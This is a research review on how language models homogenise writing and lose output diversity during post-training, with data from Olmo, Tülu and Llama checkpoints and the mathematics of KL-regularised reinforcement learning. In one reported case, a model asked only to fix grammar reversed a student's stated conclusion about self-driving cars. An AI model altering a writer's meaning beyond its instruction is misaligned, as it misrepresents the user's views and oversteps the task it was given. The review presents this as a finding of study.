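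The researchers scored each text's complexity by averaging five measures. Four are about vocabulary, such as the share of distinct words, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. They report that rewriting reduced the variance of this score by 21% to 50%, making the texts more alike in complexity, but their main results range more widely. Variance fell in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and source, by as little as 16% in one case, and rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

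According to Sourati and colleagues, the rewritten texts kept their meaning, since 87% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the original. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that models do change the meaning. They used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same first drafts using the same feedback. In plots of the embeddings, the students' revisions made small shifts in many directions, while the models' revisions made larger shifts, mostly in one direction, even when the models were asked to correct only the grammar. The models' revisions also tended to be more favourable to self-driving cars. In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed a student's statement that the perks of the cars did not outweigh the cons to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh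 the benefits.

An edit like that may barely change an essay's embedding, so high similarity is weak evidence that a writer's conclusion stayed the same. The two studies also used different models and kinds of text. Four of Sourati's co-authors read 20 pairs of Reddit stories and found almost no differences in meaning, perhaps because stories are harder to distort than arguments.

The models in Abdulhai's study also made the style less personal. When asked for a general revision, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. But this shows a shift in the average, like the middle row of the table above, which doesn't by itself show that the essays grew more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues say the essays also became less diverse, but they rely mainly on two-dimensional plots, like the one that suggested two clusters of time metaphors.

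### Which personal traits remain readable

Writing contains clues about its author, and homogenisation could erase them. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict authors' traits from their original texts, then tested the classifiers on the rewritten versions. Age, gender and party came from records of speakers in the US Congress, and the other traits came from questionnaires. The table gives the classifiers' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over random guessing was lost after rewriting.

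| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The classifiers could still predict every trait except age from the rewritten texts to some extent, though they were never very accurate. Rewriting also skewed their errors, making authors look older, more often male, more often Democratic and less empathetic than they were. Because the classifiers were trained only on original texts, some of the lost accuracy may come from this shift in average style. A classifier trained on rewritten texts might recover some of that accuracy.

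The researchers also checked whether individual clues to an author's traits remained after rewriting. Neurotic authors still used more negative-emotion words, authors who valued purity still used more religious words, and women still used more social words than men. Other links lost statistical significance, including those between extraversion and pronouns and between loyalty and words about friends. But these two correlations were weak from the start and changed little, falling from 0.064 to 0.055 for extraversion and from 0.075 to 0.060 for loyalty. The link between gender and negative-emotion words weakened much more, from a difference of 0.25 standard deviations to 0.09.

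These results are for text that a model rewrote and nobody edited afterwards. Writers who edit the output by hand may put back some of their own style.

### Published writing before and after ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance of complexity in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts, starting in January 2018. After ChatGPT's release, the variance began to fall or fell faster in all three. It had already been falling in the abstracts, though, and the change in the news trend was barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

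They also tested whether the share of texts a detector classed as AI-written helped predict later variance, beyond what past variance alone could. It did for abstracts at a lag of five months and for Reddit stories at a lag of 20 months, but not for news. The Reddit result is fragile because the data cover only two years after the release. This kind of test also cannot rule out a third factor driving both trends.

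Average complexity rose while its variance fell. Some of the complexity measures have a maximum, such as the share of distinct words, which cannot exceed 1. Texts near the maximum have less room to differ, so richer vocabulary could explain part of the fall in variance.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of homogenisation over a much longer period. It analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. Words grew longer and the papers became harder to read, but vocabulary became more varied and sentence lengths stayed irregular. The shift towards longer words began before the 2024 conference, the first whose authors could have used ChatGPT. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models accelerated an existing change.

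This result conflicts with Sourati's less than it seems to. The vocabulary measures describe variety within each paper, and the average text also became more complex in Sourati's data. To measure differences between papers, Kosch and colleagues counted the four-word phrases that papers share. They drew 25 papers from each year and used only the first 2,000 words of each, since a year with more or longer papers would otherwise appear more repetitive. Shared phrasing began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had returned to its historical level by 2026. The CHI papers therefore show no lasting convergence in phrasing, but the phrase counts do not measure whether the papers' complexity scores drew closer together, as they did in Sourati's data.

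The CHI study also shows how easily a trend can have another cause. The publisher prints a permission notice on the first page of each paper, and the extracted text included this notice more often in some years than in others. Before the researchers removed it, shared phrasing appeared to decline in the period of interest. CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, and it grew from 72 papers in 1982 to 1,703 in 2026, so both its authors and their tools have changed.

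Comparing texts from the same period avoids some of these problems. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that a detector classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. Differences between papers cannot explain these results, but differences between reviewers might, since people who delegate a review may be more lenient anyway.

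### Ideas or only wording

Several of these disagreements depend on whether researchers measure ideas or wording. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* separated the two in an experiment where people wrote metaphors alone, with metaphors suggested by AI, or with AI help only in explaining a metaphor they had already thought of. The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on its topic. Among native English speakers, similarity was 0.421 for people who wrote alone, 0.457 for those given suggestions and 0.426 for those given help with the explanation.

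When the researchers compared the metaphors together with their explanations, responses within each AI group were more alike than those of people who wrote alone, and the two AI groups no longer differed detectably in how alike their responses were. AI polishing had left the ideas about as varied as before but made their expression more uniform.

Non-native speakers started with more varied metaphors (0.398), but AI ideas made their metaphors less varied (0.451), to a level not distinguishable from that of native speakers. More than a third of the non-native speakers who had AI help used it in their own language, and this group's metaphors tended to be the most varied. However, they chose the language themselves, so it may not be the cause.

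In college application essays, by contrast, the words became more diverse after ChatGPT's release while the ideas became less diverse, both within an essay and between essays. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues found this in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, which compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants. Three controlled experiments produced the same pattern, which makes AI a more credible cause than a change in the applicants. Raters judged the later essays more creative because of their richer vocabulary, even when considering many essays together.

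So a richer vocabulary, as in the CHI papers, does not show that ideas have stayed varied. Whether ideas converge seems to depend largely on whether people ask AI for ideas or only for help expressing their own. Both kinds of study may also miss some convergence. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that earlier work measured words and ideas but not the structure of essays, such as the depth of their arguments.

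### Speech

A word that ChatGPT favours can enter a document through copying and pasting, without becoming part of the writer's vocabulary. Studying unscripted speech rules out copying and pasting. The extended 2026 version of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous.

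To estimate how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, the researchers built a synthetic control, a mix of other words that ChatGPT does not favour, weighted to match the word's frequency before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in 44% more episodes than its control predicted 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more frequent, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount. The researchers found no comparable rise when they tested earlier dates as the turning point.

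Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, when people were starting to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and later fell to 15% below the control. OpenAI's newer models also use it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common. Measuring "delve" alone could therefore make it look as if AI's influence on speech has ended.

An experiment with 496 people found that people can pick up words from a chatbot. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot randomly assigned to use one of two synonyms consistently, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% had noticed the pattern. The effect was about as large as in studies of conversations between people. The experiment lasted a single session, so it does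 not show how long the habit lasts.

Neither result shows that speech has become less varied. If people who always said "explore" start to say "delve" occasionally, they use a wider range of words. And in the experiment, people who had heard "mug" came to speak differently from people who had heard "cup". Picking up words this way makes a population's speech more alike only if most people talk to models that prefer the same words.

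## Finding the training stage at which variety is lost

To find where a model loses variety, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved at different points in training. They give the checkpoint from each stage the same requests, sample the same number of replies with the same settings, and apply the same measure of variety. A drop from one checkpoint to the next suggests that the training between them reduced variety. Because the researchers repeat each request without any information about a user, the method measures within-user diversity. It also requires intermediate checkpoints, which companies rarely publish for commercial assistants, so most of the evidence comes from open models such as Olmo and Tülu.

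Base models are the hardest to compare with later checkpoints because they may continue a question instead of answering it. Researchers can give the base model a special prompt, but then both the prompt and the training differ between checkpoints. If they use the same prompt throughout, the base model makes more mistakes, which also count as variety. An apparent loss of variety at the first stage of post-training may therefore be partly a loss of bad answers.

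### How RLHF came to be blamed

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described strange repetition in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97. The post's original title attributed this to RLHF, but its author later learned that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF and added a correction.

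By then many people had accepted the explanation. A follow-up from the same company, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found no such preference for 97. Collapse was more apparent in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples. But the follow-up measured the entropy of the next token, and a commenter objected that this can stay high even when all the replies end the same way, citing a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party.

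In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made a more controlled comparison of SFT, RLHF and best-of-N, which samples several replies and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than SFT but produced less varied output. This supported the view that RLHF reduces variety, but comparing SFT with RLHF cannot show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

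West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions. Three of these came from the Tülu 3 project and were taken after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning stage. In one test, a model repeatedly chose one of seven hiding places while an opponent searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The opponent's success rate therefore measures how much probability the model put on its most likely choice. It would be 14% if the model chose uniformly at random.

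| Version of the 70-billion-parameter model | How often the opponent found it |
|---|---|
| Base | 24.5% |
| After SFT | 46.9% |
| After DPO | 65.1% |
| After the full recipe | 66.8% |

SFT and DPO each made the model much more predictable, while reinforcement learning added little. The 8-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern.

The base models already had some of the same preferences. When West and Potts asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base models' choices were much more even, but 7 was their most common answer too. The researchers suggest that the bias may begin in the base model and that post-training makes it worse.

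They also ran a small poetry contest with human judges. On each of four topics, the judges rated a base-model poem the most original but a post-trained model's poem the most pleasant, so greater variety did not mean that people liked the poems more.

Other studies attributed the loss of variety to different stages. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs. By 2025, researchers had identified DPO as the main cause in storytelling and SFT as the main cause in reasoning. These studies used different models, tasks and training data, so their results did not show whether the method or the data mattered more.

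### Three versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined this question with 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. The checkpoints belong to three lineages that share a base model:

- **Think** is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Its SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million examples with reasoning from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
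- **Instruct** answers directly. Its SFT data consisted of about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including several GPT models, without the reasoning. It then went through the same two later stages.
- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, producing six variants with different rewards or training lengths.

The researchers used 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, mathematics, programming and questions on contested topics. They sampled 16 replies to each request at temperature 0.6 and scored the final answers without any reasoning. Their four measures covered wording, meaning, logical agreement and the effective number of different replies. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, averaged over all tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

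| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Temperature does not explain these losses. The base model's developers recommend a temperature of 1.0, and at the recommended settings its replies were somewhat more varied still.

The figure for Instruct's SFT is misleading on its own, because this stage started from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. At that checkpoint, variety had already fallen to 38% of the base model's level, and training on the broader data raised it to 62%. SFT can therefore restore variety as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the broader data, but caution that it also reflects the effect of retraining a collapsed model.

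The averages also hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing stories | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Contested topics | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| Difficult requests from real users | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |
| One-sentence news summaries | −80 | −6 | −37 | −44 |
| Algebra problems | −63 | +5 | −10 | −42 |
| Predicting a program's output | −60 | −8 | −9 | −63 |

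In both lineages, most of the loss of variety on the first three tasks came before DPO. DPO's large average effect on Instruct comes mainly from summaries, mathematics and other tasks with a narrower range of answers. So for requests where users are most likely to want variety, SFT is the main suspected cause of the loss in both lineages.

The study cannot show which feature of the SFT data was responsible, because Think and Instruct differ in how many models supplied their examples, whether the examples include reasoning, what subjects they cover and which checkpoint training started from. Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think learned a narrow set of answers because its examples came from two similar teacher models. This is plausible, but they compared finished models and did not vary the number of teachers.

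### Whether reinforcement learning is harmless

RL-Zero retained 93% of the base model's variety, but on many tasks it barely differed from the base model. A language model judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its variants answered 50% to 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always cause collapse, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning could produce a good assistant without any loss of variety.

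Reinforcement learning also narrowed some answers considerably. On GSM8K, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's variety at this stage. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that such training reduced the number of different answers a model gave, even to questions it had not yet solved. The loss on unsolved questions is harmful because the model needs to keep trying new answers to find the right one. The paper's explanation is that a model learns to give fewer different answers to the questions it can solve and then does the same with the others.

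*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compared four checkpoints of an older model, Olmo 2, using a measure based on how surprising each reply is given the earlier ones. On two sets of requests, variety fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. The researchers had specified their statistical tests in advance, which makes a chance pattern less likely. So no single stage accounts for the loss of variety in every model.

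### What kind of variety disappears

In Olmo 3, variety of wording often rose while variety of meaning fell. For stories, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between the stories' meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A model can therefore write 16 stories that differ in wording but have much the same content.

The wording score also falls when a single text repeats itself, which base models often do at low temperatures. At its recommended settings, the base model scored 0.36 for wording instead of 0.23. So the base model's repetition probably explains part of the apparent gain in vocabulary, but most of the gap remains.

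Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's written reasoning caused its answers to converge, by inserting an empty reasoning section so that the model answered immediately. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on a set of programming problems, but on most tasks the answers became little or no more varied. Instruct, which never writes out its reasoning, had lost about as much variety. The loss of variety therefore seems to come mostly from the weights.

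The researchers write that removing the reasoning never restored variety, but their own results for summaries contradict this:

| Summaries of | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News articles, several sentences | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News articles, one sentence | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

The summaries also got much worse without reasoning. For the longer news summaries, the judge preferred Think's version to a reference summary 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. The extra variety may therefore consist largely of errors and omissions.

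For six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured variety twice, once across all 16 replies and once across only the correct ones. If only the first measure falls, training has removed mistakes without narrowing the range of correct answers.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, nearly all of the lost variety came from the removal of incorrect replies. Between the base model and Instruct, variety fell from 0.411 to 0.093 among all replies, but only from 0.123 to 0.091 among correct ones. On GSM8K, most of the loss came from correct replies becoming more alike. Between the base model and Think, variety fell from 0.172 to 0.051 among all replies and from 0.135 to 0.050 among correct ones. These comparisons are approximate because a problem counts only if the model solved it at least twice, so the weaker base model's figures come from fewer and probably easier problems.

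The narrowing makes repeated sampling less useful, even on problems with only one right answer. If the base model answers each GSM8K problem 16 times and submits its most common answer, its accuracy rises from 56% to 80%. Think gains only 0.4 percentage points, partly because it is already accurate and partly because its 16 attempts are nearly the same.

Stories and opinions have no correct answers to check against, so this method cannot separate good variety from bad where the difference matters most. The judge preferred stories from Think and Instruct to those from the base model more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost variety must therefore have been incoherent or badly written stories, but the study does not show how much.

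On contested topics, the measure of logical agreement suggests that Think's replies still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, although the embedding measure showed their meanings had become much more similar. Instruct's replies tended to agree with each other. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's replies reflected a range of views or were just inconsistent.

### Planting metaphors during fine-tuning

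Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training mostly reveals preferences a model acquired in pretraining. They took the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and sampled 50 replies to each from two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3. The table gives the average similarity between replies to the same request.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
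|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that convergence is already strong after SFT. This is convincing for Olmo but less so for Tülu, whose replies became considerably more similar during DPO. Tülu's similarity scores after SFT are weak evidence of repetition because they are close to those that Schaeffer and colleagues found between replies with different ideas. DPO also had a large effect on Tülu in the hiding game.

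The requests that drew the most uniform replies after SFT were nearly the same as those that did so after DPO and reinforcement learning, so these later stages mainly strengthened an existing pattern. The comparison left out the base models because they would have needed different prompts, so it cannot show whether the pattern began with SFT or was already present in the base models.

To find out, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B themselves. They used 950 general instruction-and-answer examples, none of which asked for a metaphor, and added 30 metaphors to teach the format. None of the 30 concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that the researchers expected for them. The trained model still clearly favoured certain images for four of the topics, such as a river for time and a shadow for doubt. The metaphor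 examples can't explain those preferences, so pretraining is the most likely source.

The researchers then added one metaphor per topic and trained the model again, in four versions of the experiment. In the first, the added metaphors used the image that the model already produced most often. The second version used its second most common image, and the third used its sixth. The fourth used food images that the model had never produced, such as time as a sandwich. The researchers then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic, wording the request as in the training example.

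| Image in the added example | How often the model used it afterwards |
|---|---|
| Its existing favourite | 48% to 92%, depending on the topic |
| Its sixth choice | 1% to 12% |
| A food image | The model did not learn it |

After training on the sandwich metaphor, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its replies, even though 14 passes through the whole dataset gave it ample opportunity to memorise the metaphor. Updating all the model's weights instead of a small adapter gave the same result, and the replies contained no food images on any topic.

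Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. This is too strong, because in their own follow-up the model learned to use the sandwich example when it was repeated five to seven times in the data. They tested this only for time, but seven examples are less than 1% of the dataset. A pattern that pretraining made unlikely needs more repetition, though still not much. A developer who collects millions of answers from one or two models could easily repeat a phrase or an idea far more often.

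### Producing collapse without any post-training

The researchers also tested three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. Continuations of the plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" were fairly varied and included a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then added "Sure! Happy to help." before the same text to make it resemble an assistant's reply. With this addition, 87% of Llama's continuations compared time to a river, while 85% of Olmo's and 76% of Qwen's compared it to a thief. Continuations on other topics converged less. Llama's most common image for language, a bridge, appeared in only 21% of its replies.

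This shows that a model can collapse onto a few answers without any post-training, but not that the model learned to do so from ordinary human writing. Recent pretraining data can include text written by chatbots, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have converged more readily because it had seen more examples of instructions and answers. They did not analyse the pretraining data in detail, but in a preliminary check, an image's frequency in such data was not enough to predict which image would dominate.

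The prompt also affected how strongly a base model converged. When the researchers showed Llama three well-known metaphors before asking about time, 82% of its replies used a river. After three less conventional examples, only 27% did, and the rest used many other images. Examples about nature led to more images from nature, such as mist and seeds. The base model had therefore learned many possible answers, and the prompt influenced which ones it used.

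### Whether the two studies conflict

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine the collapse, while Fortier and colleagues trace it to pretraining. Their results are more compatible than their conclusions. Both found that base models give varied replies to a plain prompt, and that much of the convergence on open-ended requests is present by the end of SFT. But Karouzos's group measured how widely the replies were spread, while Fortier's group also looked at which answers the model preferred.

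Pretraining may determine which answers a model favours, and post-training data may determine how strongly it favours them. This would explain why a model keeps choosing a river after seeing a sandwich, and why Instruct recovered some variety when its SFT data became broader. It also fits the random-number results, in which post-trained models strongly favoured 7, a number the base models already favoured weakly.

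The favourites can change, however, which qualifies this reading. With the assistant-style opening, the Llama base model's most common images were a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and a light for hope. After the researchers' basic fine-tuning, they were a photograph, a map and a compass. Only two favourites, the river and the shadow, stayed the same. Pretraining seems to supply a set of likely answers, and the prompt and later training data determine which of them the model gives. Later data can also add new answers if it repeats them often enough.

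SFT may also reduce variety just by fixing what kind of text the model writes. Given a plain prompt, a base model might continue as a poet, a student or a spammer, and some of its variety comes from switching between these roles. SFT teaches it to answer as an assistant every time. The assistant-style prompt has a similar effect without changing the weights, which could be why it produces similar convergence. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Think and Instruct both answer as assistants but had quite different amounts of variety after SFT.

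The two groups also disagree about whether more varied SFT data would help. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers, although they note that Think and Instruct ended with similar variety despite their different data. Fortier and colleagues doubt that broader data would solve the problem, but they tested only a few metaphors in one base model. Settling the question would require training the same base model on datasets that differ only in the number of teachers, then measuring how varied its answers are and which answers it gives most often. Neither group did this, and the dataset in the metaphor experiments was less than a thousandth the size of Olmo's SFT dataset.

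## Identifying the cause of the narrowing

Several possible causes can act at the same stage, so knowing where a model loses variety does not identify the cause. Preference optimisation, for example, combines human judgements, a reward fitted to those judgements, and an objective that determines how strongly training optimises the model for that reward. Any of these could narrow the model's output, and each proposed cause implies a different remedy.

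### Predicting a mixture of authors

The text that a base model learns from has many authors. If x is a prompt, y a reply and u an author, the human distribution of replies is

p(y|x) = Σᵤ p(u|x) p(y|u,x)

Here p(u|x) is the probability that author u is writing in context x, and p(y|u,x) is the probability that this author would write y. A perfect predictor would reproduce the whole sum, including the terms for rare authors. Next-token prediction therefore does not cause the narrowing by itself, so some further step must cause it.

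In their review, Sourati and colleagues argue that this step happens during training, because training favours frequent patterns that generalise easily and smooths over minority ones. They add that the training data over-represent dominant languages and ideologies. This skew is a serious problem, but a model that copies its data faithfully is no narrower than the data. Training amplifies the skew only if the model predicts imperfectly, for example by blending a rare style into a common one because it has seen few examples of the rare style.

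Imperfect prediction can also make output too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT, which uses the same next-token penalty as pretraining, could bring a model's variety closer to the target whether it started too low or too high. This is evidence against a general tendency for prediction to narrow output, although a model could have the right amount of variety on average and still lose particular minority styles.

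A change in p(u|x) is a more promising explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model continues a prompt about time as a poet, a student or an advertiser, with equal probability. The poet uses a river in 20% of metaphors, the student in 60% and the advertiser in 10%, so 30% of the model's metaphors use a river. Post-training then teaches the model to answer every request as the same helpful assistant. If that assistant writes like the student, the share of metaphors that use a river doubles to 60%, even though the model can still imitate the poet and the advertiser.

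If the narrowing comes from imitating a single implied author, changing that author should restore variety without retraining. The assistant-style opening narrowed base models' metaphors, which fits this prediction. But imitating a single author removes only the differences between authors. It cannot make a model more repetitive than that author, and the SFT examples determine how repetitive that author is.

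### How reinforcement learning turns small gaps into large odds

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the problem in the objective that reinforcement learning usually maximises. For a given prompt, let q(y) be the probability of reply y before this training, π(y) its probability afterwards and R(y) its reward. The objective is

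Σ π(y)R(y) − β KL(π‖q), where KL(π‖q) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/q(y))

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, usually the one that SFT produced. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, and the coefficient β scales the penalty.

To find the best possible π, define a new distribution

π\*(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

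where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives R(y) = β log(π\*(y)/q(y)) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective leaves

β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which means that π equals π\*. DPO aims at the same optimum. For any two replies, the optimum implies

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [q(y₁)/q(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

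If two replies were equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.02 makes the higher-reward reply e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other after training. With a β of 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the odds exceed 10⁴³ to 1. Even when training works perfectly, it can therefore nearly eliminate a good metaphor that the reward model scores slightly below another.

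*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It shows that π\* gives some probability to every reply that q did, but this rules out collapse only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. At odds of 148 to 1, someone who sampled 50 replies would have about a 29% chance of seeing the rarer one.

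The coefficient β also determines whether the trained model is more likely to produce a reply with a higher reward or one that was more probable before training. In one of GX-Chen's worked examples, the first reply has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 before training, and the second has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. They become equally likely when β is 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13, and the second becomes more likely when β is smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that the penalty can preserve several good answers or only one, whether it measures the divergence as KL(π‖q) or KL(q‖π), although researchers often blame collapse on the use of KL(π‖q).

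When two correct answers earn the same reward, the exponential term becomes 1, so their odds relative to each other stay the same as before training, whatever the value of β. Reinforcement learning therefore never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. GX-Chen's group tested this by training a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

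The model collapsed more than the formula explains. At the optimum, it should have kept its original odds of choosing 1 over 2, not reversed them. The training process presumably caused the extra narrowing, perhaps because a number that came up more often by chance was reinforced more and so came up even more often.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the penalty only opposes it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) made a similar point about training with no penalty. The two accounts are compatible, since the formula approaches pure reward maximisation as β approaches zero. They differ mainly in the remedy. The 2026 paper divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that at the optimum each outcome's probability is proportional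 to its reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and adjust the rewards of replies that pass a quality threshold. They choose one of these replies, z, as an anchor and give every other one, y, the reward R(z) + β(log q(z) − log q(y)). This cancels q(y) in the formula, so all the replies that pass the threshold become equally likely. With this change, the Qwen model produced 1 and 2 about equally often in many runs.

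The results on creative requests were less clear. The base model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer per request. The model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, gave 3.96, and the one trained with the better version of the new method gave 4.62. But the new method's answers were no more varied in meaning than GRPO's, as measured by embeddings. GRPO had barely reduced the number of kinds, so there was little collapse to repair.

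Olmo 3 is further evidence that the objective does not always cause a large loss of variety. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the reinforcement learning stage of the Think and Instruct versions had no KL penalty, yet it changed their average variety only slightly. The rewards depended mostly on whether answers were correct, so many replies could tie for the highest reward. A learned reward model rarely gives two replies the same score, which should make narrowing more likely.

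### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference data would cause collapse even if the reward model and the optimisation were perfect. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and Zhang's group proposes that annotators therefore favour conventional replies. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

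R(y) = R_true(y) + α log q(y)

where R_true is the real usefulness of the reply, q(y) is its probability under the base model and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ q(y) × exp(R_true(y)/β) × exp((α/β) log q(y))

The last factor equals q(y) raised to the power α/β, so

π\*(y) ∝ q(y)^γ × exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1. When replies are equally useful, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 3. Their cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

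*Verbalized Sampling* measured the bias on 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when another base model, GLM 4.5, did. A reply that was one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

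This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that the bias accounts for much of the collapse. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or organisation, and a base model may assign a higher probability to the clearer one, in which case part of α reflects real quality.

The size of the effect also depends on the units. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply, but the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. With β at 0.02, inserting their estimate of 0.57 directly into the formula would give an exponent of 29.5. If every reply has 100 tokens, the effect of α on the whole reply is a hundred times smaller, and the exponent is about 1.3. The three jokes would then have probabilities of roughly 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17, whereas with an exponent of 29.5 the first would have nearly all the probability.

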